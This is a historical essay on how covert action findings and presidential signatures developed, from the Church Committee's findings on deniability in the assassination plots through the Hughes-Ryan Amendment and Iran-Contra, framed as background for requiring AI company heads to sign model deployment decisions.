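# Presidential Signatures on Covert Action Findings and Personal Accountability for AI Deployment

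## What was plausible deniability, and what did the Church Committee find?

Plausible deniability is the ability to deny involvement in an act when nobody can prove the denial false. In American government, the term is mostly used for covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. A president must approve each covert action in a finding, a formal determination that the operation is needed. Congress first required findings in 1974, and the law now requires them to be in writing, with a signed copy sent to Congress. For much of the 25 years before 1974, officials had run secret operations in ways that let presidents say they had known nothing. A similar rule could require the head of an AI company to sign each decision to put a new model into use. Whether that rule would help depends largely on what went wrong in the White House and the Central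 Intelligence Agency (CIA) without one.

"Plausible deniability" has meant two things. State deniability is a government's ability to deny to outsiders that it was behind an operation. Executive deniability is a leader's ability to deny having known about or approved what subordinates did. A government can keep the first while giving up the second if the president signs a secret order for an operation that the country publicly disowns. American practice in the 1950s and 1960s did not keep the two separate. The Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, blamed this for much of what it disliked.

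### The approval system

The National Security Council (NSC), the president's council of senior foreign-policy and defence officials, made state deniability official policy on 18 June 1948. Its directive NSC 10/2 told the CIA to run covert operations, defined as activities planned so that, if anyone uncovered them, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". According to the *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary history of American diplomacy, the directive allowed propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition, subversion of hostile states and help for underground resistance movements. It did not cover espionage or open fighting by recognised military forces. The definition concerned what unauthorised people could learn and did not address what the president should know.

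Between 1949 and 1952, the director of central intelligence, who headed the CIA, approved 81 covert action projects on his own authority, according to the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976). He coordinated them with a panel from the State and Defense Departments that had no power of approval. President Eisenhower tightened the rules in 1954 and 1955. A directive of December 1955, NSC 5412/2, made representatives of the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president responsible for approving covert action. Officials called this body the Special Group. It became the 303 Committee in 1964, after a book made the old name public, and the 40 Committee in 1970, partly because the press had printed the number 303.

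A CIA station abroad or a regional division at headquarters normally drafted the proposal. Officers in the Directorate of Plans, the clandestine operations branch, could approve low-cost, low-risk projects themselves, while the most expensive and riskiest needed the CIA director's approval. Until 1963 the director also decided whether a project went to the Special Group, where he, the president's national security assistant, the deputy secretary of defense and a senior State Department official considered whether the operation would achieve its aim, how likely it was to succeed, and whether it was "proper" and in the national interest. The chairman then decided whether the president needed to review it. *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, the chapter in which the Church Committee described this process, quotes an internal CIA memorandum that called the procedures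 of 1955 to 1963 "somewhat cloudy". In 1963 the Special Group settled on informal criteria for which projects it should see, including risk, political sensitivity and the chance of exposure, and the CIA adopted a cost threshold of $25,000.

The Church Committee estimated that the Special Group and its successors had individually considered only 14 percent of the several thousand covert action projects since 1961. The CIA itself judged the other 86 percent to be low-cost and low-risk, such as placing an article in a foreign newspaper. It also often opened a separate project for each of several contacts serving a single programme that the Special Group had approved as a whole. But one of the small projects was the recruitment of an agent, codenamed QJ/WIN, to spot people with criminal connections in Europe. The CIA later considered using that agent in a standing capability for assassination.

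Besides reviewing the projects it did see, the Special Group was also meant to shield the president from them. Committee investigators described it and the 40 Committee as "circuit breakers" that kept covert action out of the Oval Office. Richard Helms, who ran the Directorate of Plans from 1962 and the CIA from 1966, used the same image in testimony quoted in the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). He said the group existed so that such things "did not explode in the President's face".

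The records of Operation Mongoose, the Kennedy administration's programme to overthrow Fidel Castro, show how plausible deniability worked. An enlarged Special Group, which included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, supervised the programme. In March 1962 the group presented its guidelines to President Kennedy, and the minute recorded that it had received "tacit authorization" to proceed. Six days later the members read the minute, agreed unanimously that "higher authority" had given no authorisation, tacit or otherwise, and asked for an amendment to show that the group itself had decided. An earlier draft of the guidelines had mentioned the president, and somebody changed that to "higher authority" as well. A historian with only the corrected papers would conclude that the president had attended a long discussion of the programme and approved nothing.

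### The plots against Castro

CIA officers tried on and off from 1960 to 1965 to have Castro killed. Their schemes included poisoned cigars, an exploding seashell and a diving suit dusted with fungus, none of which left the laboratory. In the attempt that went furthest, the CIA offered American gangsters $150,000 to kill Castro, and poison pills apparently reached Cuba. The Church Committee reconstructed who knew of this from a 1967 report by the CIA's inspector general and more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony, which also covered the other plots.

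Officials used ambiguous language from the start. In December 1959 the head of the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division recommended in a memorandum that "thorough consideration be given to the elimination of Fidel Castro", and Allen Dulles, the director, approved it. A month later Dulles assured the Special Group that the CIA did not have "a quick elimination of Castro" in mind.

In the autumn of 1960, Richard Bissell, head of the CIA's Directorate of Plans, and Sheffield Edwards, the director of security, briefed Dulles and his deputy on the gangster plot. According to the inspector general, Edwards deliberately avoided any "bad words". He called the plot "an intelligence operation" and described a channel running "from A to B to C", in which A was the CIA's go-between, B was the gangster John Rosselli and C was the principal in Cuba. Dulles only nodded, which Edwards took as tacit approval.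 By then, the CIA's intermediaries had approached the gangsters.

Bissell was certain that Dulles had understood what Edwards meant, and the inspector general thought misunderstanding unlikely given who was in the room. The only person who had helped write the inspector general's report and still worked at the CIA in 1975 disagreed, arguing that avoiding plain words made it less likely that Dulles understood. The written record does not settle the question. Edwards told the FBI in May 1961 that Dulles was completely unaware of the contact with the go-between. When confronted with this, Bissell said it flatly contradicted his own memory and guessed that Edwards had been protecting his superior. If Bissell was right, Edwards made a false statement to preserve deniability, and in 1975 that statement served as evidence that Dulles was innocent.

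Bissell never raised the plot with Eisenhower or Kennedy. He assumed that Dulles would have done so "circumlocutiously". In *Findings and Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the assassination report, the committee declined to rely on that assumption. For it to be true, Dulles had to have known of the plot and gone privately to two presidents (which Helms testified the doctrine forbade), and both presidents had to have recognised a murder plot in a roundabout description.

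Communication up the chain of command failed again when the CIA's leadership changed. John McCone replaced Dulles as director in November 1961, and Helms took over from Bissell in February 1962. That April William Harvey, who now ran the gangster plot, handed poison pills to Rosselli in Miami. According to Harvey, he and Helms agreed not to tell McCone. Harvey testified that in April the operation was not far enough along to tell the director, and that by August it was too late because he had decided to end it. Helms thought the plot would probably come to nothing. Both also relied on Dulles's supposed approval. McCone learned of the plot only in August 1963, from a memorandum suggesting that it had ended before he arrived.

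In May 1962 Edwards and the CIA's general counsel told Attorney General Robert Kennedy about the gangster plot but said it was over, which Edwards knew was false. When Helms learned that Kennedy had been misled, he did not correct the error. Kennedy complained that nobody had consulted him, but according to the CIA officials present, he did not tell them that assassination was wrong or forbid it. The inspector general reported that in the autumn of 1963 Helms agreed to let a senior officer introduce himself as Kennedy's personal representative to a Cuban official who wanted to kill Castro. Nobody asked Kennedy for permission to use his name. The same Cuban had earlier become upset when a case officer spoke of assassination. The officer noted that the Cuban objected only to the word, not the act, and accepted "eliminate."

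While this went on, the group supervising Mongoose required plans in what one of Harvey's assistants called "nauseating detail", down to the slope of the beaches and the composition of the sand. Harvey reported to the group in person soon after his April trip to Miami. He described agent teams and intelligence sources but did not mention the pills. The detailed reporting rules failed to bring the most serious act to light because the officers who knew of it decided that the rules did not cover it. Helms said the group would not have expected to hear about assassination because it was not on the group's list of items.

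McCone and Helms disagreed about what the orders meant. In a memorandum of April 1967, McCone recalled that officials had talked for years of how to "dispose of", "remove" or "knock off" Castro, and wrote that these terms all referred to replacing the Cuban government. Helms heard the same talk and took it as permission to kill. He testified that the administration had asked the CIA to get rid of Castro and set no limits on the means. Senator Charles Mathias reminded him of the king who asked who would rid him of Thomas Becket, and Helms agreed that the comparison was fair. When senators pressed him on why he had never sought a plain instruction, Helms said that CIA officers felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the Oval Office" and that he could not imagine any cabinet officer "wanting to sign off on something like that".

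The committee's explanation was that the two men had different backgrounds. People with long experience of covert operations might take urgent words to mean killing, while others would not. This fits the views of Bissell, a former academic, and one of Helms's assistants, who had spent his career on staff work. Both thought that killing a foreign leader would need explicit approval. But the committee warned against relying too heavily on this explanation, because two officials with no covert experience had heard remarks about the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba as urging or permitting murder. McCone's memorandum also needs some caution, because he wrote it after a newspaper column had accused the CIA of trying to kill Castro. The most telling evidence comes from Helms. In 1970 President Nixon pressed him hard over Chile, and this time he did not take the pressure as permission to kill anyone.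 Helms said the pressure was just as intense, but he had "already made up my mind" that the CIA would not do such things while he was director. So the limit on what the CIA would do depended far more on the subordinate's conscience than on the president's words.

### What the committee could and could not establish

The committee examined plots or coups involving five foreign leaders, and its findings on presidential responsibility differ from case to case.

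| Target | American role | Presidential authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | Plots to kill him from 1960 to 1965, all of which failed | Not enough evidence to conclude that Eisenhower, Kennedy or Johnson authorised them |
| Patrice Lumumba, Congo | Poison sent in 1960; Congolese rivals killed him in 1961, with no evidence of American involvement | A "reasonable inference" that Eisenhower authorised the plot, but no finding that he did |
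| Rafael Trujillo, Dominican Republic | Support, pistols and carbines for dissidents, who shot him in May 1961 | Kennedy knew of the dissidents' intention by early May; the day before the killing he cabled that the United States could not condone assassination |
| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | Encouragement of a coup in 1963, during which he died | No American official authorised the killing |
| René Schneider, Chile | Support for coup plotters who planned to kidnap him; he died of gunshot wounds in October 1970 | No American official authorised the killing |

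The committee came closest to a finding against a president in Lumumba's case. Minutes of high-level meetings in 1960 record talk of the need to "dispose of" him and a refusal to rule out any activity that might help in "getting rid of" him. Robert Johnson, an official at one NSC meeting, testified that he had understood Eisenhower to order the killing. Others at those meetings remembered no such order, and the minutes do not settle the question. Dulles did authorise a plot, and CIA officers in the Congo believed that the order came from the president. They had heard this from colleagues, who had heard it from Bissell, who had assumed that Dulles had the president's approval.

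In Schneider's case, the president undoubtedly gave an order. In September 1970, Nixon told the CIA to stop Salvador Allende, a socialist, from becoming president of Chile, and not to involve the 40 Committee. Schneider, the army's commander, stood in the way because he opposed any coup. The CIA then sent machine guns to Chilean officers on the authority of middle-level staff, who did not consult even the CIA officer in charge of the programme. White House officials had kept in touch with the plotting until 15 October, but the committee could not tell how much they knew after that date. Kidnappers shot Schneider on 22 October when he resisted. Nixon's instruction, which the committee called a "blank check", set the goal but left the methods to whoever was carrying it out.

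Overall, the committee could not establish who had authorised the assassination plots or why the evidence was so poor. *Findings and Conclusions* leaves two possibilities open. Plausible denial may have worked, and a president had given an order that nobody could now trace. Or the system of command may have been so loose that the CIA had tried to kill foreign leaders without any president's express approval. The surviving files would look much the same in either case, although the failures are very different.

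The committee did not accept ignorance as an excuse. It said presidents had a duty to find out about major activities and to prevent the ones they did not want, so they "should have known" of the plots whether or not they did. It admitted that this was a demanding standard. The finding is a judgment about responsibility, not evidence of what any president knew. The committee blamed both CIA officers and their superiors. The officers had failed to tell their superiors, for reasons the committee found inadequate and inconsistent. Some had thought assassination too sensitive to mention, and others had thought it not important enough. Their superiors had given vague instructions, had not asked questions when warning signs reached them, and had never ruled assassination out. Helms issued the first written order against assassination in 1972, and it applied only inside the CIA.

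### Five practices and a causal claim

The committee then named five practices that it thought particularly dangerous:

1. Officials stretched plausible denial beyond hiding the country's role from foreigners, and used it to shield their own superiors from knowledge and so from responsibility.
2. They used euphemism and roundabout language for serious matters such as assassination.
3. They treated general approval of a broad programme as enough to justify specific acts within it, such as the delivery of weapons.
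4. They assumed that permission from one director or administration carried over to the next without anyone renewing it. The committee called this "floating" authority.
5. They built covert capabilities without careful review by policymakers, which created the further risk that somebody would use a capability because it was there. Early in 1961 Bissell told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, about a project to develop a capacity for assassination. Bundy did not object, and Bissell did not mention that an attempt on Castro was already under way.

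The committee was especially scornful of euphemism, which it thought defeated its own purpose. Subordinates had to tell a superior enough to understand what was going on, but little enough that the superior could later deny knowing. Any hint clear enough to rule out a misreading also gave the superior that knowledge. The committee wanted subordinates to describe their proposals in "brutally frank" language.

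The list rested on the committee's claim that reckless action becomes substantially more likely when policymakers believe nobody will ever reveal their decisions. This claim matters most for any scheme of signatures, but the committee stated it more confidently than its evidence justified. It had picked its cases because of allegations of assassination, and it had no comparable set of operations in which officials expected exposure. It had not shown what the policymakers believed about their chances of being found out, and in the Castro plots it could not even show that policymakers had made the decision. The recklessness it documented best was that of Bissell, Helms and Harvey, who were hiding the plot from most of their own superiors as well as from the world.

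The committee's documents also allow a partial test of its theory. The group that supervised Mongoose worried about exposure. The disputed minute of March 1962 records a long discussion of "visibility, noise level and risks entailed", and the group shied away from sabotage for most of that year, which annoyed Robert Kennedy and Harvey. Officials were cautious when they had to put their names to a plan and thought about who might notice, while the murder plot, which nobody brought to them, went ahead. This contrast fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one programme against one country, and the same officials may have been cautious for other reasons.

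The committee was almost as harsh about state deniability. It wrote that the doctrine was "at times a delusion and at times a snare". It thought it naive to suppose that the United States could hide its sponsorship of something as large as the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles in April 1961, and it concluded that whenever the country resorted to such tactics, its role was ultimately exposed. That conclusion goes too far, because the committee was looking mainly at operations that had attracted attention, and such a sample would leave out any operation whose sponsor stayed hidden. The judgment seems right for large paramilitary operations, but the cases in the assassination report cannot show how often denial succeeded for the thousands of small projects that the Special Group never saw.

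Press exposure did not end state deniability either. A newspaper column alleged in 1967 that the CIA had used the Mafia against Castro. Yet in the autumn of 1975, President Ford's advisers still argued that "official acknowledgement" of the plots would have a shattering effect abroad, according to papers posted on the report's fiftieth anniversary by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. They could no longer keep the allegations secret, but they evidently still saw value in not admitting to the plots.

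### What the committee did not see

President Ford tried to stop the assassination report. He ticked the option on a list under which no report would appear, and wrote to Church that publication would do grievous damage to the country. Church refused Ford's request on 4 November 1975, and the committee released the report on 20 November.

The obstruction had begun much earlier. In *‘An act of insanity and national humiliation’*, a study of the Ford administration's papers, Trenta (2018) argues that the White House and the CIA worked from the outset to contain the inquiries. Within days of the first newspaper revelations in December 1974, Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, wrote of the need to head off a full congressional investigation. He then urged Ford to confine the president's own commission of inquiry to the CIA's domestic activities, which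 would have kept it from examining assassination. Trenta finds the administration's first response focused, whereas earlier historians had described it as clumsy. Trenta also rejects the common view that William Colby, then CIA director, willingly told Congress everything.

Some of what the administration withheld from the committee has since come out, chiefly on Chile. The National Security Archive lists three examples. The White House withheld Helms's handwritten notes of an NSC meeting on 6 November 1970, three days after Allende took office, in which he recorded Nixon saying that "if there is a way" to bring Allende down, "we should do it". Kissinger concealed the existence of transcripts of his telephone calls with Nixon, Helms and others, which would have revealed his leading part in the effort against Allende. The CIA withheld records of $35,000 in "hush money" that it paid to Schneider's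 killers to help them leave the country.

None of this proves that anyone in Washington ordered Schneider's death, but it does make the absence of a finding by the committee weaker evidence that something did not happen. The committee had reported, based on the evidence it had, that the CIA had withdrawn active support from the group that carried out the kidnapping. It did not know that the CIA had afterwards paid members of that group to disappear. The administration had assured the committee that it had produced all the relevant evidence, though the committee noted that more conclusive material might still exist. The Chilean papers do not resolve the questions about Castro and Lumumba, and the committee's separate study of covert action in the Congo was still secret fifty years later.

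By the end of its work, the Church Committee believed that Congress had already dealt with the worst of the problem. In April 1976 it wrote that plausible denial, at least as it applied to the president, "is dead", because the finding required by the 1974 law would in effect compel the president to become aware of each major operation. About ten years later, John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, kept a covert scheme from the president to give him deniability.

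## What did the Hughes-Ryan Amendment require in 1974?

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which the Church Committee credited with ending plausible denial, became law before the committee existed. President Ford signed it on 30 December 1974 as one section of a foreign aid act, and the Senate voted to create the committee on 27 January 1975, according to the U.S. Senate's *Church Committee Created*. The amendment took its name from its sponsors, Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa and Representative Leo Ryan of California. Their main complaint was that Congress did not know what the CIA was doing. They were responding to earlier disclosures, especially about Chile, because Congress had not yet seen the committee's evidence about Castro and Lumumba.

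### The disclosures behind the amendment

*Dancing in the Dark*, Justice Department lawyer Cinquegrana's history of the rules on covert action, traces the amendment to a decade of revelations that ended with Chile. On 1 August 1974, Representative Michael Harrington proposed limits on CIA operations meant to "manipulate and intervene in the internal affairs of foreign countries". He listed many operations that had already come to light, including a coup in Guatemala, the Bay of Pigs and the building of an army in Laos. He complained that the CIA had "the best of both worlds" because it chose which members of Congress to tell.

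Chile soon became the main issue, after CIA director William Colby's testimony about it to a House subcommittee leaked. On 16 September a reporter asked Ford whether his administration's policy was to destabilise other democracies. The CIA's *Covert Action Reporting to the Congress*, a file of papers from that autumn, includes the exchange. Ford answered that the United States had only helped opposition newspapers and parties in Chile to survive. He added that the 40 Committee reviewed every covert operation and that the responsible committees of Congress received the information. Neither claim was true of Chile, because Nixon had kept the 40 Committee out of the 1970 coup plotting and members of Congress had heard about only eight of the 33 covert projects there. If Ford believed his answer, he did not know how the approval system had worked.

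Senator James Abourezk and Representative Elizabeth Holtzman wanted to ban covert operations. The Senate rejected Abourezk's ban on 2 October by 68 votes to 17, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Several senators who opposed the ban agreed that covert operations needed control, but said they knew too little about them to vote for abolition. Senator Howard Baker doubted that any of them could tell whether the CIA's covert operations were conducted properly, "or conducted at all, or for what purpose".

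Hughes offered his amendment to remedy that ignorance. He told the Senate that the public and Congress were "largely in the dark" and could not judge whether the CIA's operations were justified. He called the amendment "only a beginning", a temporary arrangement until Congress worked out a permanent one. Ryan wanted the relevant committees to have "access to information about overseas activities" that affected foreign policy.

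In the remarks Cinquegrana quotes, the two sponsors talked about what Congress knew, not what presidents had avoided knowing. Radsan (2009), a former CIA lawyer, writes in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action* that the amendment ended a president's ability to deny knowledge of a covert action. Radsan bases this on the Church Committee's explanation, which came after the law had passed. The amendment did make the president decide, but the argument that this would stop presidents from hiding behind subordinates came largely from the committee.

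Radsan also lists the CIA's intervention in Angola and its domestic spying among the causes, but the Angolan operation took place in 1975, and Seymour Hersh's newspaper report on domestic spying appeared on 22 December 1974, after the Senate had agreed to the final text. In *Covert Action*, a Congressional Research Service report, Cumming (2006) cites covert military operations in Southeast Asia, which fit the dates better. Assassination was also part of the background. Abourezk and Holtzman named it as one result of CIA meddling, but Congress had few details until the Church Committee reported.

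### How the wording changed

Hughes's first draft was stricter than the law Congress passed. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3394* (1974) gives the draft as Hughes submitted it on 1 October. The Senate passed a milder version on 4 December, while the House worked from Ryan's text. The table's final column shows what the U.S. Congress (1974) enacted.

| | Hughes's draft, 1 October | Senate version, 4 December | Enacted text, 30 December |
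|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | CIA and all other agencies | CIA and all other agencies | CIA only |
| Activities covered | "covert action operations" | "operations in foreign countries" under the CIA's 1947 charter | "operations in foreign countries" |
| What the president must find | The operation is "vital to the defense of the United States" | The operation is "important to the national security" | The operation is "important to the national security of the United States" |
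| What the president must send | A report of the finding and a "detailed description" of the operation | An "appropriate" report of the finding and an "appropriate" description | A "description and scope" of the operation |

The CIA influenced some of these changes. In a letter of 14 November, its legislative counsel, George Cary, compared the Hughes and Ryan texts for the White House budget office. Cary preferred "operations in foreign countries" because it avoided "admitting to covert action in United States Statute". He also preferred "important" to "vital", since a strict reading of Hughes's test might require a threat to the nation's territory. He endorsed neither version, arguing that no committee had held hearings on the idea, that briefings already promised to Congress made it partly redundant, and that it might intrude on the president's constitutional powers.

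On 11 December the House made one small change to Ryan's text. The Congressional Record (1974) shows that Representative John Burton added "and until" after "unless", so that the ban on spending would apply "unless and until" the president acted, and nobody objected. House and Senate negotiators then chose the House version. The CIA got the two phrases Cary had wanted but lost the word "appropriate", which he had valued because it would have let the president leave out extremely sensitive details. The Senate approved the whole aid bill by 49 votes to 43 on 17 December, according to Voteview. That vote is a poor guide to support for the amendment because the bill also dealt with aid to Indochina, Israel, Turkey and many other places.

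### What the law required

The enacted section barred spending "by or on behalf of the Central Intelligence Agency" on foreign operations, except those "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence". The ban applied "unless and until the President finds that each such operation is important" to national security. The president also had to report the nature and scope of each operation to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion". The section did not apply during a declared war or when the president was using powers under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat.

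Congress enforced the rule through its control of public money. It did not declare covert action legal or illegal, and the section set no penalty for an official who ignored it. Because the ban covered only the CIA, a president could in principle avoid it by giving an operation to another agency. Hughes's draft would have closed that gap. Senator Walter Mondale, who served on the Church Committee, warned in 1976 of a similar danger for the Senate's new intelligence committee, noting that the Defense Department had played an important part in covert operations in Chile, Laos and Cambodia.

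For the CIA, however, the section was very broad. Leaving out the term "covert action" created more uncertainty about definitions, although Cary had argued that it would remove it. Read literally, the section could require a finding for routine help to another American agency abroad. In October 1977 the Justice Department advised officials to include borderline cases. In its view, an operation needed a finding if it had any purpose besides gathering intelligence, even a secondary one. An operation also needed a finding if the United States acted openly but the CIA's part was secret. The CIA had already taken a narrower view in January 1976, when it told a House committee that the law did not cover its dealings with friendly foreign intelligence services or its management and support work. Cinquegrana found no sign that Congress objected.

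The reporting rule was also ambiguous. "Unless and until" suggests that the president had to report before the CIA spent anything, while "in a timely fashion" leaves room for a later report. Supporters of presidential power argued that a later report was enough. Their opponents replied that Congress could not cut off money for something that had already happened. President Carter tested the rule in the winter of 1979–80, when the CIA smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran disguised as a Hollywood film crew. Canadian diplomats were hiding the six, and Canada would cooperate only if Carter did not tell Congress. He agreed, and the administration informed Congress afterwards. Radsan thinks this arguably broke the law. Frank Carlucci, then the CIA's deputy director, later said that the six would still have been in Iran if the administration had refused Canada's condition.

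### The law did not require a signature

The word "finds" means only that the president must reach a conclusion. Radsan points out that the amendment did not require a finding to be in writing. In practice, administrations usually put findings in writing and the president signed them. Foreign Relations of the United States describes a signed finding as the step that allowed the CIA to spend money. The law did not require written findings until 1991.

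Other parts of the same act show that Congress knew how to require a more formal statement from the president. To end a suspension of military aid to Turkey, the president had to determine and "certify" to Congress that Turkey was complying with American law. To give a country much more military aid than planned, he had to include a formal determination in a report to Congress. For covert action, he had to report a description of the operation and its scope, but the section did not clearly require him to send the finding itself. Hughes's draft did require a report of the finding, which would have made it harder for a president to claim a finding he had never written down.

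Ford's own staff seem to have read the enacted text in much the same way as Hughes's draft. The White House's *Enrolled Bill Report S. 3394* (1974), which Ford used to decide whether to sign, summarised the rule as requiring the president to report "that each such operation is important to the national security". The file also contains a letter from Colby, who feared leaks because six committees would now receive reports and House rules let every member see committee records. He suggested that Ford issue a statement calling for secrecy. The CIA's draft had Ford say that the government must rigidly control such activities and that "I am exerting that control". This line is the file's clearest acceptance of presidential responsibility, but the CIA wrote it for a statement meant mainly to keep Congress from spreading secrets. The CIA withdrew the suggestion before Ford signed the bill.

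### Worldwide findings and "Perspectives"

Administrations soon had to decide what counted as "each such operation". The CIA ran many small projects, and a president could hardly study every newspaper article it placed abroad. Late in Ford's term, officials began to use worldwide findings, also called general or generic findings. A worldwide finding covered a category of lower-risk work toward a broad policy goal, wherever the CIA had people who could do it. The work relied on existing agents and contacts with friendly foreign services, and it sometimes consisted of routine training or buying equipment for them.

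A new kind of paper called "Perspectives" gave the details. The CIA drafted each one, setting out the themes its officers should stress in support of a particular policy. The State Department then assessed the diplomatic risks and checked that the plan fitted American policy. Once the two agreed, the CIA sent the paper to its posts abroad, which had to report periodically on what they had achieved. At first, neither the president nor the White House committee that reviewed covert action had to approve these papers.

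Riskier work needed its own finding or a memorandum of notification. Carter's administration first used these memoranda to add operations to an approved worldwide objective when the operations carried higher risks, cost much more or focused on a particular place. The CIA and the State Department had to agree on each memorandum and then take it to a wider group of officials from several agencies. Later, officials used memoranda for significant changes to any finding, while a new covert action still required a new finding. The procedure for worldwide findings became stricter in 1978, when the president began authorising each action as a separate line item added to an existing worldwide finding, and Perspectives papers supplied only the details.

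For a year or two, a worldwide finding could work much like the general approvals that the Church Committee had criticised, with the president accepting a broad aim and officials below him choosing the particular acts. This is hard to reconcile with the word "each" in the law. The CIA and the State Department also decided which operations were too minor for the president. The CIA's earlier judgments of that kind give reason for concern, since one of its small projects had recruited QJ/WIN, the agent it later considered using for assassinations.

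But worldwide findings differed from the old system. Officials were supposed to use them only for lower-risk work, whereas the general approvals that most worried the committee had led to weapons deliveries and murder plots. The State Department now had to clear the details. Under Carter, the CIA also usually told Congress of new operations within 48 hours, including those set out in Perspectives papers. Before 1978, Congress could therefore learn of a particular operation that the president had never reviewed. This did more to address Hughes's complaint that Congress was uninformed than to address the committee's similar complaint about the White House.

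The Church Committee did not expect anyone to examine every minor project separately either. It recommended that Congress receive advance notice of major projects and of groups of small ones. The worldwide finding was a reasonable answer to the same problem. Its main defect was that, until 1978, the president did not have to approve the individual items. How much harm this did is unclear, because the State Department's history describes the procedures but not what CIA officers did under them.

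### The 1980 Act

The Intelligence Oversight Act of October 1980 mostly changed the rules for informing Congress. By then, as many as eight committees were entitled to reports, because each house had created an intelligence committee since 1974. The act limited reporting to the two intelligence committees and required the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence to keep them "fully and currently informed". It generally called for notice before an operation began, but stated that the committees did not have to approve the operation.

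In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president could limit advance notice to eight members of Congress, who became known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who gave no advance notice had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion", the disputed phrase from 1974, and explain the lack of advance notice. The act also applied only as far as it was consistent with the president's constitutional powers, which gave presidents another argument for withholding notice.

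The 1980 act amended the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, as a note to the United States Code on the website CustomsMobile shows, although Cumming writes that the act repealed it. The CIA still could not spend money on a covert action without a presidential finding. But the ban on spending still applied only to the CIA, and the law still did not require the president to write down or sign the finding.

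## How did findings fail in the Iran-Contra affair?

President Reagan went further than the law by requiring, through an executive order and a National Security Decision Directive (a formal instruction to the agencies), that he personally approve every covert action in writing. Yet in 1985 and 1986 his administration ran two covert operations in which some actions had a signed finding, one had a finding that he signed afterwards, and others had none.

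The CIA had been arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, under presidential findings and with money from Congress. In October 1984 Congress cut off the money through the Boland Amendment. Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul", and Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, took over the work using funds from foreign governments and private donors. A second operation began in the summer of 1985, when Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing seven Americans whom militants held hostage in Lebanon. North came to run this operation too. He relied on the Enterprise, a private network of companies and Swiss bank accounts that Richard Secord, a retired general, had set up with Albert Hakim, a businessman. North used profits from the missile sales to help the Contras, and this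 transfer of money became known as the diversion.

A Lebanese publication exposed the missile sales on 3 November 1986, and Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the diversion three weeks later. House and Senate committees held joint hearings and published a shared report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). In December 1986, a federal court appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel to lead the criminal investigation. According to the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, Walsh obtained some of the most revealing notes by senior officials only in 1991 and 1992, long after the committees had finished.

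### Missiles without a finding

Israel sent Iran 504 TOW anti-tank missiles in August and September 1985, and the captors released one hostage. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had opposed such sales. Reagan signed no finding and did not notify Congress. Raul quoted the committees' draft in *Declassification of Report*, a White House memorandum of October 1987. The draft said that the decision "was made so casually that it was not written down" and that nobody told Shultz and Weinberger at the time.

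Without a document, nobody could later prove what Reagan had decided. *President Reagan*, a chapter of Independent Counsel Walsh's final report, sets out the three answers Reagan gave in early 1987 to the Tower Commission, a review board he had appointed under former senator John Tower. Reagan first said that he had approved the August shipment. About two weeks later he said that he did not recall approving it in advance. Finally, he wrote to the board that the simple truth was "I don't remember -- period." His diary for 23 August 1985 mentions a secret telephone call from Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, about the hostages and some decisions that were "easy to make". The board thought he had most likely approved the sale before the first missiles left, but could not settle the question.

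For the next shipment, in November 1985, Israel needed help moving HAWK anti-aircraft missiles. North turned to the CIA, which provided a cargo plane from an airline it secretly owned. The plane flew 18 missiles to Tehran on 24 November. A day earlier John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had told a colleague that the agency could pass messages for the White House but could not take part without a finding. McMahon testified that he had not known about the plane.

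A year later, in December 1986, Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper tried to justify the shipments. He argued that the TOW sales had needed no finding because only the NSC staff had taken part. For the HAWK shipment, he relied on McFarlane's testimony that Reagan had approved it orally beforehand, and reasoned that this approval was itself the finding that the 1974 law required. If spoken approval is enough, the only evidence of a finding may be the memory of an adviser who needs the finding to justify his actions. Walsh objected that Reagan had ignored his own orders about written approval, but he did not think a criminal prosecution was the way to decide whether a president must obey his own orders.

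### The retroactive finding

The CIA pushed for a written finding. After the HAWK flight, officers from the operations branch briefed Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel. He tentatively concluded that the agency needed a finding for what it had already done, and said that no more flights should leave until someone had looked into the matter. He then dictated a draft, which the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988) reproduced in an abridged edition of their report.

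Sporkin's text allowed the CIA to help "private parties" free the hostages and noted that Iran might receive munitions as part of the effort. It directed the CIA not to brief Congress until the president said otherwise. In the last sentence, Sporkin wrote that all earlier actions by American officials in support of the effort "are hereby ratified". He did not mention better relations with Iran, which the administration later gave as the main purpose of the sales.

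The ratifying sentence was meant to protect the officials who had helped with the flight. It could not stop the shipment, which had already landed. It was also hard to reconcile with the words "unless and until" in the 1974 law.

William Casey, the CIA's director, telephoned McFarlane and Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, to make sure that Reagan had approved the operation and would sign the finding. On 26 November Casey delivered the draft to John Poindexter, McFarlane's deputy, who was about to succeed him. Over the following days Casey, McMahon and Clair George, the head of CIA operations, repeatedly asked whether the president had signed. Poindexter testified that he had never been happy with the document, because its only stated aim was to trade arms for hostages. He gave it to Reagan without the usual review, and he and Meese testified that nobody had consulted Meese.

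Reagan signed the finding on 5 December. In his diary that day he called the hostage effort a "complex undertaking with only a few in on it" and wrote that he would not describe it even there.

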